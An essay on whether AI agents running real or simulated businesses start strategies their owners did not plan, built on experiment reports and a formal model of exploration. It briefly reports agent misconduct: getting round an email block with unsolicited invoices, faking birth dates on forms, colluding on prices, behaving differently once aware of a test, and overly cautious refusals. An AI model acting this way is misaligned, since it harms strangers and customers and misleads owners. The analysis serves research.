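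The two bodies of evidence are also hard to compare, partly because they come from different models. A company has more reason to announce a conjecture its AI proved than to list those it failed to prove, while Epoch AI chose its tasks before it knew how the models would do. The Unique Games Conjecture also came with an exact statement of what to prove, which people had written years earlier, whereas a firm deciding what business to be in has no such statement to work from.

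Without an outside check, a model could in principle judge its own ideas instead. The Kickstarter results suggest that some models are good at judging ventures proposed by people, but in Epoch AI's November comparison, models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that invents a new line of business may therefore judge its promise less well than the same model would judge someone else's proposal.

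If quick tests do matter, models should be most inventive in the parts of strategy that a firm can try out in days, such as a price, an advertisement or a small new product. Many initiatives combine a part like this with a part that no quick test can settle. The Supportability team could learn fairly soon whether a tool caught faults in customers' networks, but it could not quickly test whether ease of support deserved a place among the unit's official aims. A model that was excellent at building the tool might have been no help with the second question.

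## What have AI agents done when given a business to run?

AI agents have run snack shops, a gift shop, a café and more than 20 small online businesses. No agent in the cases below clearly started something outside its owner's strategy, though a few episodes come close. Most of the other cases don't count because the owner had asked for a new business or had given the agent a mandate so wide that almost nothing could fall outside it.

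### A snack shop that took requests

In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs tests AI agents and has since set up most of the AI-run businesses described here. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the office's messaging system to deal with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. It was supposed to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic told it that it could stock more unusual items as well as the usual office snacks.

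One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items." It often quoted a price without checking what a cube would cost. The shop's sharpest loss came from buying many cubes and then pricing them below what it had paid.

The cubes look like a new line of business. Like the trilingual call center, they began with a customer's request. Claudius committed money to them, and it originated a little of the idea itself when it treated a run of odd orders as a product category. But its instructions allowed unusual items, so the cubes fell within the official strategy. If Anthropic had only told Claudius to run a snack shop, the same purchases would arguably have been autonomous.

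Claudius did not face resistance or need conviction, as the call center's manager did. It agreed to most requests, giving discounts to almost everyone and at least one tungsten cube away for free. An agent that agrees this readily will sometimes end up in a new business without having judged it worth entering.

The "Custom Concierge" service also began with an employee, who suggested taking pre-orders for specialized items. Claudius then announced the service to the whole office. This changed how the shop sold things more than what business it was in.

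Claudius also missed an obvious opportunity. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. Claudius accepted an unprofitable request for cubes but didn't act on the very profitable one for Irn-Bru, which suggests that it wasn't choosing among its customers' ideas by their value.

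Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for keeping track of customers, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and reported to an AI chief executive. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was among the most useful changes. The shop began to make money and rarely had a losing week.

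By December 2025 the business had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic made the strategic decision to expand into the two new cities because its employees there felt left out, and it had Claudius set up shop in their offices. Anthropic also added a second agent, Clothius, to make the shirts, hats and other merchandise that staff were asking for. Many of these products earned a decent profit. Both strategies were induced, because people chose them and the agents followed.

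The metal cubes did better in this phase. Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave logos on them in-house, and Clothius sold some types at a profit. The purchase is the closest thing to ratification in Project Vend, because one of the organizations running the experiment invested in a product line that began with a joke and an agent's willingness to buy stock.

A product engineer asked Claudius to agree on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The AI chief executive drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions, and the shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price in January was higher, or receive it if the price was lower. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and they dropped the plan.

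Betting on onion prices is a different business from selling snacks, but the idea again came from a customer, and the agents hadn't yet committed any money. The AI chief executive did remark, without being asked about other goods, that the same model could work for other bulk goods. This was one line in an enthusiastic message, but a person's unofficial initiative might start with a similar thought.

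Incompetence probably doesn't explain why the agents initiated so little. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents made all the business decisions. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, who doubts that humans could now run the machine in Anthropic's office much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's account also shows that the agents clearly got better at running the shop, although people still chose its direction.

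### Andon Market and the room at the back

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna much more freedom. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was told to open a store and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and chose the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

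Andon Market opened in mid-April. A few weeks later Luna gave a telephone interview, which Sherwood News published as *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. Luna said retail sales were the core of the business, but it was also considering renting space at the back of the shop to other AI-driven businesses, possibly including an embroidery operation.

This is the best candidate for autonomous strategic behavior in any of the AI-run businesses. Being a landlord is different from keeping a shop, and Luna itself described the rent as separate from the core model. But the idea could easily have come from Andon Labs, which specializes in AI-driven businesses, and Luna said "we" were experimenting with it. Luna also described only a possibility, with no tenant and no money spent. Andon Labs holds the lease, so it would presumably have to approve a tenant.

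Luna's account isn't very reliable either. The shop's voice agent had earlier promised to call the interviewer back, which it couldn't do. Luna also talked of opening more Andon Markets in other cities and said that Andon Labs had built it to scale. But in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders denied that they were trying to build a chain of AI-run shops. Signing a second lease would have been a striking departure from its owners' strategy, but Luna only answered a journalist's question about expansion, which a language model will nearly always do.

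Luna had considerable autonomy in everyday matters. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under its name, Luna says that in one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work, and staff schedule changes, all without human sign-off. It referred larger matters to what it called its board, a few people at Andon Labs. In the Sherwood News interview, it said these included store hours, large purchases and policy changes.

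Luna also said a board member had criticized it for being too cautious about prices and stock and told it not to defer everything. The same person questioned why it kept reordering bottled water, and Luna then canceled the order and offered tap water. In both cases a person had to push Luna to reconsider a routine, so it seems unlikely to question the shop's purpose on its own.

The dismissal in August 2026 of an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts fits this pattern. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Pandey (2026) concludes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that agents have difficulty acting without direct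 prompts. Poor memory explains at least part of the delay, since Luna couldn't apply a policy it had lost track of. Either problem would make it hard for an agent to champion an initiative, which requires returning to an idea repeatedly for months.

The shop has not done well. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. By then, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist.

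Bad results can be a reason to change direction, as they were at Intel. Luna had falling funds, a vague mandate and permission to make its own decisions, but it apparently kept running Andon Market as a gift shop. In spring the shop sold tea, chocolate, stationery, art prints, records and tungsten cubes at $225 each. In September it sold board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. Many human owners would have given a new shop longer than five months before changing direction.

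Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. The lead agent posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates by telephone and offered them jobs, according to Lichtenberg, and the café passed a Swedish labor inspection. All of this is induced, since a café needs staff. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that the fees for running the AI model often equaled or exceeded the day's revenue.

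### Fifteen businesses on request

In its latest experiment, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), Andon Labs asked agents to come up with a business as well as run it. The benchmark compares three of the most capable models available: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes businesses that launched on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours on Pion, Andon's platform for AI-run companies. Each had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create other agents to help. The agent could not contact strangers to sell to them. It had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and offer something customers couldn't get from a chatbot.

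All 15 lost money.

| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up: 4 sales, lost $177 | Exhibit Volume: no sales, lost $18 | Giltpost: no sales, lost $303 |
| Tacky & Bright: no sales, lost $95 | Shack Atlas: no sales, lost $30 | Pine & Crew: no sales, lost $130 |
| Translated by Tomorrow: 1 sale, lost $104 | Jolly Take: no sales, lost $81 | Hearthwish: no sales, lost $273 |
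| Same Day Funeral Programs: 2 sales, lost $503 | Gathered Portrait: no sales, lost $254 | DayRun Print: no sales, lost $311 |
| Rescheck Desk: 4 sales, lost $134 | Nolan Drawing Office: no sales, lost $64 | ClearLoad: 1 sale, lost $265 |
| **Average loss: $203** | **Average loss: $89** | **Average loss: $256** |

Most of Claude's $698 in revenue came from funeral programs ($338) and from reports builders need to show that a design meets energy codes ($316). These are sensible niches because customers need the documents quickly and will pay for them. Both services are also familiar, so they count as extrapolations on Csaszar and colleagues' ladder.

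The rules visibly shaped the ideas. Translated by Tomorrow, Same Day Funeral Programs and DayRun Print all seem to advertise the 24-hour delivery rule in their names. The agents cleverly turned a condition set by Andon into their selling point, which is how structural context is supposed to work in a large firm.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It asked for human help 21 times and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. According to Andon, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that Andon thinks Astra reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data.

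Whether or not Astra was pessimistic, it was right about this contest, because an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. A new business has to spend money before it earns any, and 77 hours leaves almost no time to earn it back. The funeral business had the highest revenue, $338, but also the biggest loss, because it spent about $840. A longer contest might have shown whether its customers were worth what they cost.

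It is also hard to know how well people would have done. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, and Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same average sale, Claude's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640, roughly $940 more than they did. Together they lost $1,013, so they would still have fallen slightly short of breaking even, before counting the cost of making the extra products.

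Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. Twice it did so by entering made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude refused to do. It also promised customers things it didn't yet have, and it lost the most money.

MMM-Bench tests whether an agent can invent a business when asked. Andon requested all 15 ventures, and the agents had no existing business to depart from, so none of the ventures could count as autonomous strategic behavior, however original. An agent might do well on this benchmark but, if given a bookshop to run, never consider selling anything else. The results are useful evidence about the quality of agents' ideas, which matters if an owner plans to ask for them.

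### Agents told to make money

Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests agents on real businesses, gave the most open mandates. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, and prompted them to make as much money as they could, starting immediately. They earned nothing apart from $5 that one agent paid itself, and the model fees came to about $2,800.

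The words "starting now" probably influenced what the agents chose to sell. The agent running on Grok 4.5 chose to rewrite résumés because it expected people to pay for that immediately. The one using GPT-5.6 Sol decided it needed something it could sell without inventing a product, so it offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours. People asked to make money quickly would probably choose familiar services too.

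In a Bottleneck Labs run, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 was selling reviews of public software projects, and it sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company Stripe would email the invoices itself. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices. The agent was still trying to sell software reviews and had only found another way to reach people, though its reasoning included the word "pivot" and Bottleneck Labs describes the episode as a major strategic decision.

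Almost every agent also chose to pause itself for most of the 72 hours, and one paused for more than 40 hours without a break. The agents still had time, equipment and some money left. Having these to spare doesn't seem to lead an agent to explore unless something prompts it to, though these agents may have been sensibly waiting for replies to emails and advertisements.

An earlier experiment is more informative in one way, because the business already existed. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours to grow GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, as much as possible. It made several legitimate improvements to the software and then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new customers. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue. The agent could have replaced the app with a different product, but it tried to promote the one it had. The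 prompt had asked it to grow the app, though, and a day is hardly enough time to conclude that an app has no future.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations avoid the problem of short runs. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year, and scores it on how much money it has at the end. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the real businesses of MMM-Bench. That test lasted only 77 hours and was very different from a simulated year, but the contrast is still a good reason not to infer too much about real businesses from simulated profits.

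Agents may also realize that they are in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a post in which Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. Claude took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and suppliers that fail. Claude placed small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A model that suspects it is being tested has good reason to respond to the problems it is given, but little reason to start something that may not be scored.

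The more basic problem is that a simulation contains only what its designers put in. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a fictional startup for 500 days through a programming interface for tasks such as pricing, marketing and budgeting. The best agents write programs to forecast customer losses and future cash, and most models struggle. This is a demanding test of whether an agent can carry out a strategy and adjust it. But if an agent thought the startup's customers would pay for training courses, it couldn't offer them unless the designers had written courses into the simulation, so all the initiatives it can take are induced.

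Simulations are better at showing what agents do with the options they have. RetailBench, a simulated shop, examines whether an agent keeps its strategy stable over time. That is useful to know before trusting an agent with a real shop, but stability is nearly the opposite of starting something new. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete with each other, some have coordinated their prices, which would be illegal in many real markets. This shows that agents can find a profitable arrangement their owner may never have considered. However, they were still selling the same snacks for more money, so price coordination belongs in the same category as the invoices to strangers rather than the trilingual call center.

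### Why the businesses are a weak test

The episodes that come closest to autonomous strategic behavior each fail, or may fail, on a different condition.

| Episode | Outside the official strategy? | Began below the top, without a request from above? | Committed resources? | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes | No, the instructions allowed unusual items | Yes, after a customer's joke | Yes | In effect, when Andon Labs bought the engraving machine |
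| New York and London | Yes, at first | No, Anthropic chose them | Yes | Anthropic's own decision |
| Onion contract | Yes | Yes, after a customer's suggestion | No | No, the agents canceled it |
| Renting out the back room | Probably | Unclear | No sign of it | Unclear |
| MMM-Bench businesses | No, there was no strategy yet | No, Andon asked for them | Yes | Andon's own request |

Anthropic's employees complicate the second condition because they were customers who also worked for the company that had set up the shop. Claudius often treated what they said as instructions. When an employee suggested pre-orders, Claudius may not have distinguished a customer's suggestion from an employer's instruction.

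Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training that makes models helpful. In its words, the agents made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." This training probably makes an agent quick to take up other people's ideas, so customers can push it into a new business. It may also make an agent less likely to pursue an idea that nobody has mentioned, because being helpful is mostly responding to people. All the agents here ran on commercial models, which developers train to be helpful, so we can't tell from these cases whether agents with different training would behave differently.

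Most of the businesses also had no settled strategy for an agent to depart from. Luna itself wrote the plan for Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in April.

The largest weakness is that nobody ran the same businesses with people in charge. A person hired to look after an office vending machine for a year would probably not start a new line of business either. The telecommunications support unit gives a rough idea of how often people start new projects on their own. Mirabeau found seven autonomous projects there in ten years, or about one every 17 months, in a unit with many managers and a much larger budget. If a single shopkeeper started them at that rate, which seems generous, there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing none in about five months at Andon Market. So Luna would probably have produced no clear case there even if it were as enterprising as the whole unit.

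The record does count against the stronger prediction that agents with money and freedom would quickly pursue plans their owners hadn't imagined. Agents had both money and freedom in several of these experiments, and they mostly sold familiar goods, asked for guidance, broke rules to finish a task, or waited.

A company with customers and an established strategy would be a better place to look for strategy that an agent originates. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, which is meant to let other owners hand their businesses to agents. Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and let an AI run it. An agent that took over a ten-year-old plumbing supplier, for example, would inherit its products, habits and staff. If the agent then put some of the firm's money into something outside its usual business, without anyone suggesting it, the staff would notice because they know what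 the firm does.

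## Would AI agents that choose strategy keep exploring?

AI agents that chose a firm's strategy would probably try several business models, settle on ones that pay well, and leave some better ones untried. A formal model predicts this, and most tests of how language models explore support the prediction. But the formal model assumes that markets never change and that agents can't expand their own options, and both assumptions are doubtful.

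In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026), Nataliia Neshenko and Michael Ryall of Florida Atlantic University imagine a market in which every firm has its own AI agent to recommend a business model, and the firm always adopts it. The agents can keep choosing forever, so the short time limits of the experiments with real businesses don't apply.

### How the agents choose

Each agent works within a frame, the set of business models and outcomes that it can represent and compare. The frame includes:

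- a catalog of business models, among them every new one that the agent could assemble from known resources and activities
- a catalog of outcomes that the agent can record, such as cash flow or market share
- a set of forecasting theories, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every business model
- a weight λ for each theory, which is how likely the agent thinks the theory is to be true

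The agent also knows how much cash each outcome would bring in. The catalogs can hold trillions of entries but must be finite.

In each period the agent picks a business model *b*, sees an outcome *c*, and updates the weight of each theory *e* by Bayes' rule:

new λ(e) = λ(e) × e(c | b) ÷ [sum over all theories e′ of λ(e′) × e′(c | b)]

Here e(c | b) is the probability of the outcome under theory *e*. Suppose a shop's agent gives equal weight to two theories about discounting. The chance of a good month is 80% under the optimistic theory and 40% under the pessimistic one. After one good month of discounting, the weight on the optimistic theory rises from a half to two thirds.

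The agent then forecasts the cash flow from each business model over the next T periods and picks the one with the best forecast. T can be very large, but it is finite because the agent has to store its forecasts. The forecasts account for what the agent would learn by trying something new, so it experiments whenever it expects that to increase its cash flow. But it sees results only for the business model it used, so a shop that never discounts gets no direct evidence about discounting.

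Neshenko and Ryall deliberately make assumptions that favor the AI. For example, they assume that each agent's theories include a true one, which no real forecaster can count on.

### Why the agents settle down

The market ends up in a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which everyone's predictions are right about what they do, but may be wrong about what they never try. Neshenko and Ryall prove that for any margin of error ε > 0, there is, with probability 1, a finite date after which two conditions hold for every firm:

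- The agent's choice is the best one according to its own T-period forecasts.
- |μ̃(A) − μ(A)| ≤ ε for every event A in the firm's future, where μ̃(A) is the probability that the agent gives the event and μ(A) is the true probability.

The proof works because theories that predict badly keep losing weight, while the true theory always retains some. The agent's forecasts therefore approach the truth about what the firm will actually experience. Once the forecasts are close to the truth, an experiment whose result the agent could not foresee would violate the second condition, so such experiments must have become rare.

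Neshenko and Ryall give an example with two firms that sell the same product. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and the price falls as total output rises. Both agents initially believe that 22.5 units will earn the most, about 837, and that 30 units would earn 778. Both produce 22.5, so the price stays high and each earns about 1,013 in a normal period. A firm that switched to 30 units while its rival stayed put would earn 1,125, but neither agent ever finds this out. The firms end up sharing a monopoly's profits at their customers' expense, without any agreement or threat.

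The agents in this example compare only one period's profit, so they place no value on what a trial would teach them. They also keep a separate forecast for each output level, and producing 22.5 units teaches them nothing about producing 30. The general model allows theories that connect business models, so an agent might correctly conclude that an untried business model is poor.

The proof also doesn't show when the agents will reach equilibrium or how much of the catalog they will have tried by then. Neshenko and Ryall think new business models will probably become rare long before the catalog runs out. This is plausible if the catalog holds trillions of entries and each trial takes months, but it is a judgment about likely cases and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

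A settled market could still look innovative. A firm whose business model is to research and launch new products may do so for decades without changing that model.

### An illustration with two business models

In this example with invented numbers, business model A pays 10 per period. Nobody has tried model B, which the agent believes pays 20 per period with probability q and 4 otherwise. One trial would reveal which. The agent values income in each period at 90% of the same income one period earlier (a discount factor of 0.9) and, for simplicity, looks ahead forever.

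Staying with A is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. If B turns out well, it is worth 200. If B turns out badly, the agent earns 4 once and goes back to A, which is worth 4 + 0.9 × 100 = 94. Trying B is therefore worth

200q + 94(1 − q) = 94 + 106q

This is more than 100 only if q exceeds 6 ÷ 106, or about 0.057. If A yields 15 instead, staying is worth 150 and trying B is worth 139 + 61q, so the threshold rises to about 0.18. An agent that sets q at 0.1 would try B when A yields 10 but not when A yields 15.

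| Situation | The agent tries B if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| A pays 10 | 0.057 |
| A pays 15 | 0.18 |
| A pays 10, and the agent looks only five periods ahead | 0.13 |
| A pays 10, and the agent looks only one period ahead | 0.375 |
| A pays 10, and the discount factor is 0.99 | 0.006 |

Now suppose A pays 10 and the catalog holds 1,000 unrelated business models like B, each with a 3% chance of paying 20. The agent tries none of them, although about 30 of them would double its income. This is sensible because finding one would take about 33 trials on average. After discounting, the search would cost about 46 in lost income and bring in only about 24.

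So it isn't always a mistake to leave better business models untried, but it is if the agent's beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose 30% of the untried business models are good and the agent thinks 3% are. Because it expects so few to be good, it doesn't try any, and so it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

### Surprises and a manager who adds a business model

For their convergence result, Neshenko and Ryall first assume that the agents' frames are complete, meaning that the agents can record every possible outcome. They then allow surprises. When an agent meets an outcome it has no category for, it adds one, extends its theories to cover the outcome, and starts learning again. Only finitely many outcomes are possible, so the surprises eventually stop and the market settles.

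In their model, a surprise adds an outcome to the agent's frame but never a new business model. A bookshop's agent could add the category "customer offered to sell us a book," but it couldn't open a second-hand section unless its catalog of business models already included that option.

Finally, they introduce a human manager who suspects that the catalog lacks something valuable but doesn't know what. In each period, the manager has a fixed chance of discovering a business model to add. An addition restarts learning at the manager's firm and can surprise its rivals, whose catalogs stay the same. Once the manager has found everything, the market settles into a new equilibrium, so human intervention restarts exploration only temporarily.

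### Good profits discourage change

The manager may also prefer to leave a comfortable market alone. Neshenko and Ryall consider a single search for a cheaper way to do business, and show that it is worthwhile for the manager only if

η δᵈ (2ω − 1) s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η (1 − δᵈ) V

On the left, η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the saving per period, d is the number of periods before the market settles again, and δ is the discount factor. ω is the chance that the market returns to comfortable profits instead of fierce competition. On the right, K is the cost of searching, φ is the cost of disruption (such as retaliation by rivals), and V is the value of carrying on as before.

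In another invented example, η = 0.5, s = 3, d = 2, ω = 0.8, δ = 0.9, K = 1 and φ = 0. The left side is about 7.3. If the firm now earns 10 a period, V is 100 and the right side is 10.5, so the manager does nothing. If it earns 5 a period, V is 50 and the right side is 5.75, so the manager searches. The firms whose agents do best have the least reason to disturb them, much as Intel's success with personal computers made it hard for other ventures at the company to win support.

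This result depends heavily on the assumption that the firm gives up all its usual profit while the market settles. If the firm tested the idea in one branch and kept 80% of its profit meanwhile, the right side would fall from 10.5 to 2.9 and the search would be worthwhile. But the formula seems to understate the losses from fierce competition. Neshenko and Ryall describe profits falling almost to zero, yet the formula subtracts only an amount equal to the hoped-for savings. A full collapse would make managers of profitable firms more cautious.

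The model also leaves out new firms, which have no comfortable profits to protect. Neshenko and Ryall expect new firms to do even more of the experimenting with new business models if established firms let AI choose their strategy.

### Frames and official strategies

Neshenko and Ryall distinguish two kinds of innovation. Innovation within the frame occurs when a firm first uses a business model that was in its agent's original catalog. Frame-expanding innovation is possible only because someone has added to the catalog. This distinction resembles the one between induced and autonomous behavior, but a frame is what a decision-maker can conceive of, while an official strategy is what top management has endorsed. Either kind of innovation can therefore fit or depart from the official strategy.

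| | In the agent's original catalog | Missing from the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the official strategy** | An agent running a shop for new books also sells them online | A retailer that competes on quality discovers that customers disagree about what quality is |
| **Outside the official strategy** | The bookshop's agent starts selling second-hand books | Ted Hoff's general-purpose chip at Intel, arguably |

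The match also fails because the manager who expands the frame is at the top of the firm, whereas autonomous initiatives start below the top. The agents are at the top too, since their firms always follow their choices. The theorem is therefore about AI agents acting as top management. It is still relevant to agents in lower positions, because an agent that has stopped trying untested business models won't start one that its owner left out of the plan.

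### Can an agent notice what its frame lacks?

Neshenko and Ryall think that people can sense when their view of a business is missing something, and that current AI can't. A language model can list things it might not know, but they think it is only repeating phrases from its training, without detecting any specific gap. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly argues that current agents vary their actions at random instead of building and improving a predictive model of what they are investigating. It adds that an agent with open-ended curiosity would also have to decide for itself what to predict.

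Recent results weaken this view. Neshenko and Ryall rely partly on a 2023 finding that AI did much worse than people on a set of abstract puzzles. The latest version of those puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by a leading model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

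GPT-6 Astra also invented its own shorthand for the rules of the games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and revise it when it failed. The models also had to work out which parts of the screen were objects, which is close to expanding a frame.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), one setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its past reasoning, and the other compressed long histories. The large effect of these settings suggests that memory was part of the earlier problem. Companies that test an agent with poor memory could easily underestimate how well it explores.

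But failure is obvious in a game, because the level stays unsolved. A profitable business gives no such sign that a better one exists. An agent might be very good at diagnosing failures and still have no reason to keep exploring when nothing has failed.

### Can only people add to the frame?

In the model, only people add business models, because the catalog is software that staff must update. The agents that have run real shops had fewer limits, since an agent with a browser and a bank card can try almost anything it can describe and pay for.

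Neshenko and Ryall could reply that anything a language model can describe was in its catalog from the start. But AI has already produced new constructions in mathematics, so such a catalog might leave out very little, and the manager would have little to add. Lock-in would then depend on what the agent tries, which is what the theorem is about.

The proof doesn't require a person to add the business models. Neshenko and Ryall acknowledge that the manager doesn't need superior abilities, only knowledge of different things. A customer, a supplier or a second AI model with different training could add business models too.

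The assumption that markets don't change may matter more. In the model, the same choices by all firms always produce the same odds. If a new technology halved the profit from business model A, the agent's forecasts would be wrong and it would have to learn again. Real markets change often enough that an equilibrium might not last long, although even then the agent may consider only the nearest alternative.

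### How much do language models explore?

Neshenko and Ryall's agents stop exploring when they calculate that they should, but real language models often stop sooner. Many tests use bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) traces this research to a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which found that language models rarely explored reliably. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explored too little even when information was valuable. Making the models' output more random changed how their behavior looked but not their underlying strategy.

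In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five language models chose which chemical or biological experiments to run next. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their recorded reasoning, but mostly picked candidates close to those they had already tested. Telling them to explore made no difference. They explored more when they could learn from past results only through a statistical tool, but this didn't clearly lead to better discoveries.

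Agents may therefore intend to explore but fail to do so. An agent that has read five years of a bookshop's records might try to find a new business and propose another way to sell new books.

The names of options can also discourage exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three small models options with attractive or unattractive names. The models tended to stay with an attractively named option, even when others had higher payoffs. They explored much more when all the payoffs were negative, although the differences between the options were the same. If agents in business behave similarly, a modest profit could stop them from looking further, even without the calculation in Neshenko and Ryall's model.

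Newer models still show some of this. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 11 models with college students on 20 text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The three best students in each game varied their actions more than the agents did. After a worse round, these students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

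One agent in these games came close to a self-confirming equilibrium on its own. It was combining ingredients to make gems, and after several failures it decided that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating recipes it knew. In another run, a single failed combination led an agent's memory system to write a rule against many untried combinations, including one that would have worked.

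The comparison favors the humans, because the researchers picked the best from the 21 to 30 human players in each game. These top students found better strategies, with highest scores averaging 84.3 against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same setup as the other models. But Opus 5.5 used the strategies it found more consistently, averaging 61.0 across all rounds against the students' 53.5.

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 contrasts with these results, probably partly because the scoring differs. Li and colleagues' text games give points for partial success, so an agent can settle for a mediocre strategy, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to solve a level to make progress. Partial success also earns money in business, so the text games are probably the better guide here. But no agent in these tests had to choose a business model, let alone do so over several years.

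### Paying agents to explore

Neshenko and Ryall's agents try something new only when they expect it to pay. An owner could require an agent to explore anyway, as insurance against the agent being badly wrong about what it hasn't tried. In the illustration where A pays 10, suppose the owner makes the agent try an untested business model once every 20 periods. Each failure costs 6, so the policy costs at most 0.3 a period, or 3% of the profit from A. The agent would find a good business model after about 67 periods on average if 30% of the untried ones are good, and after about 670 if only 3% are.

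An exploration budget alone may not achieve much. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore an environment before they received a task. They explored poorly, and the information they gathered sometimes made them perform worse on the task.

More specific help seems to work better. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget for noisy laboratory tests. Three models spent most of it retesting candidates. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they retested less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data. An AI model could supply the list. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that language models are useful for suggesting candidates when there are many options. An owner could have one model list businesses the shop has never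 tried and have the agent running the shop test a few.

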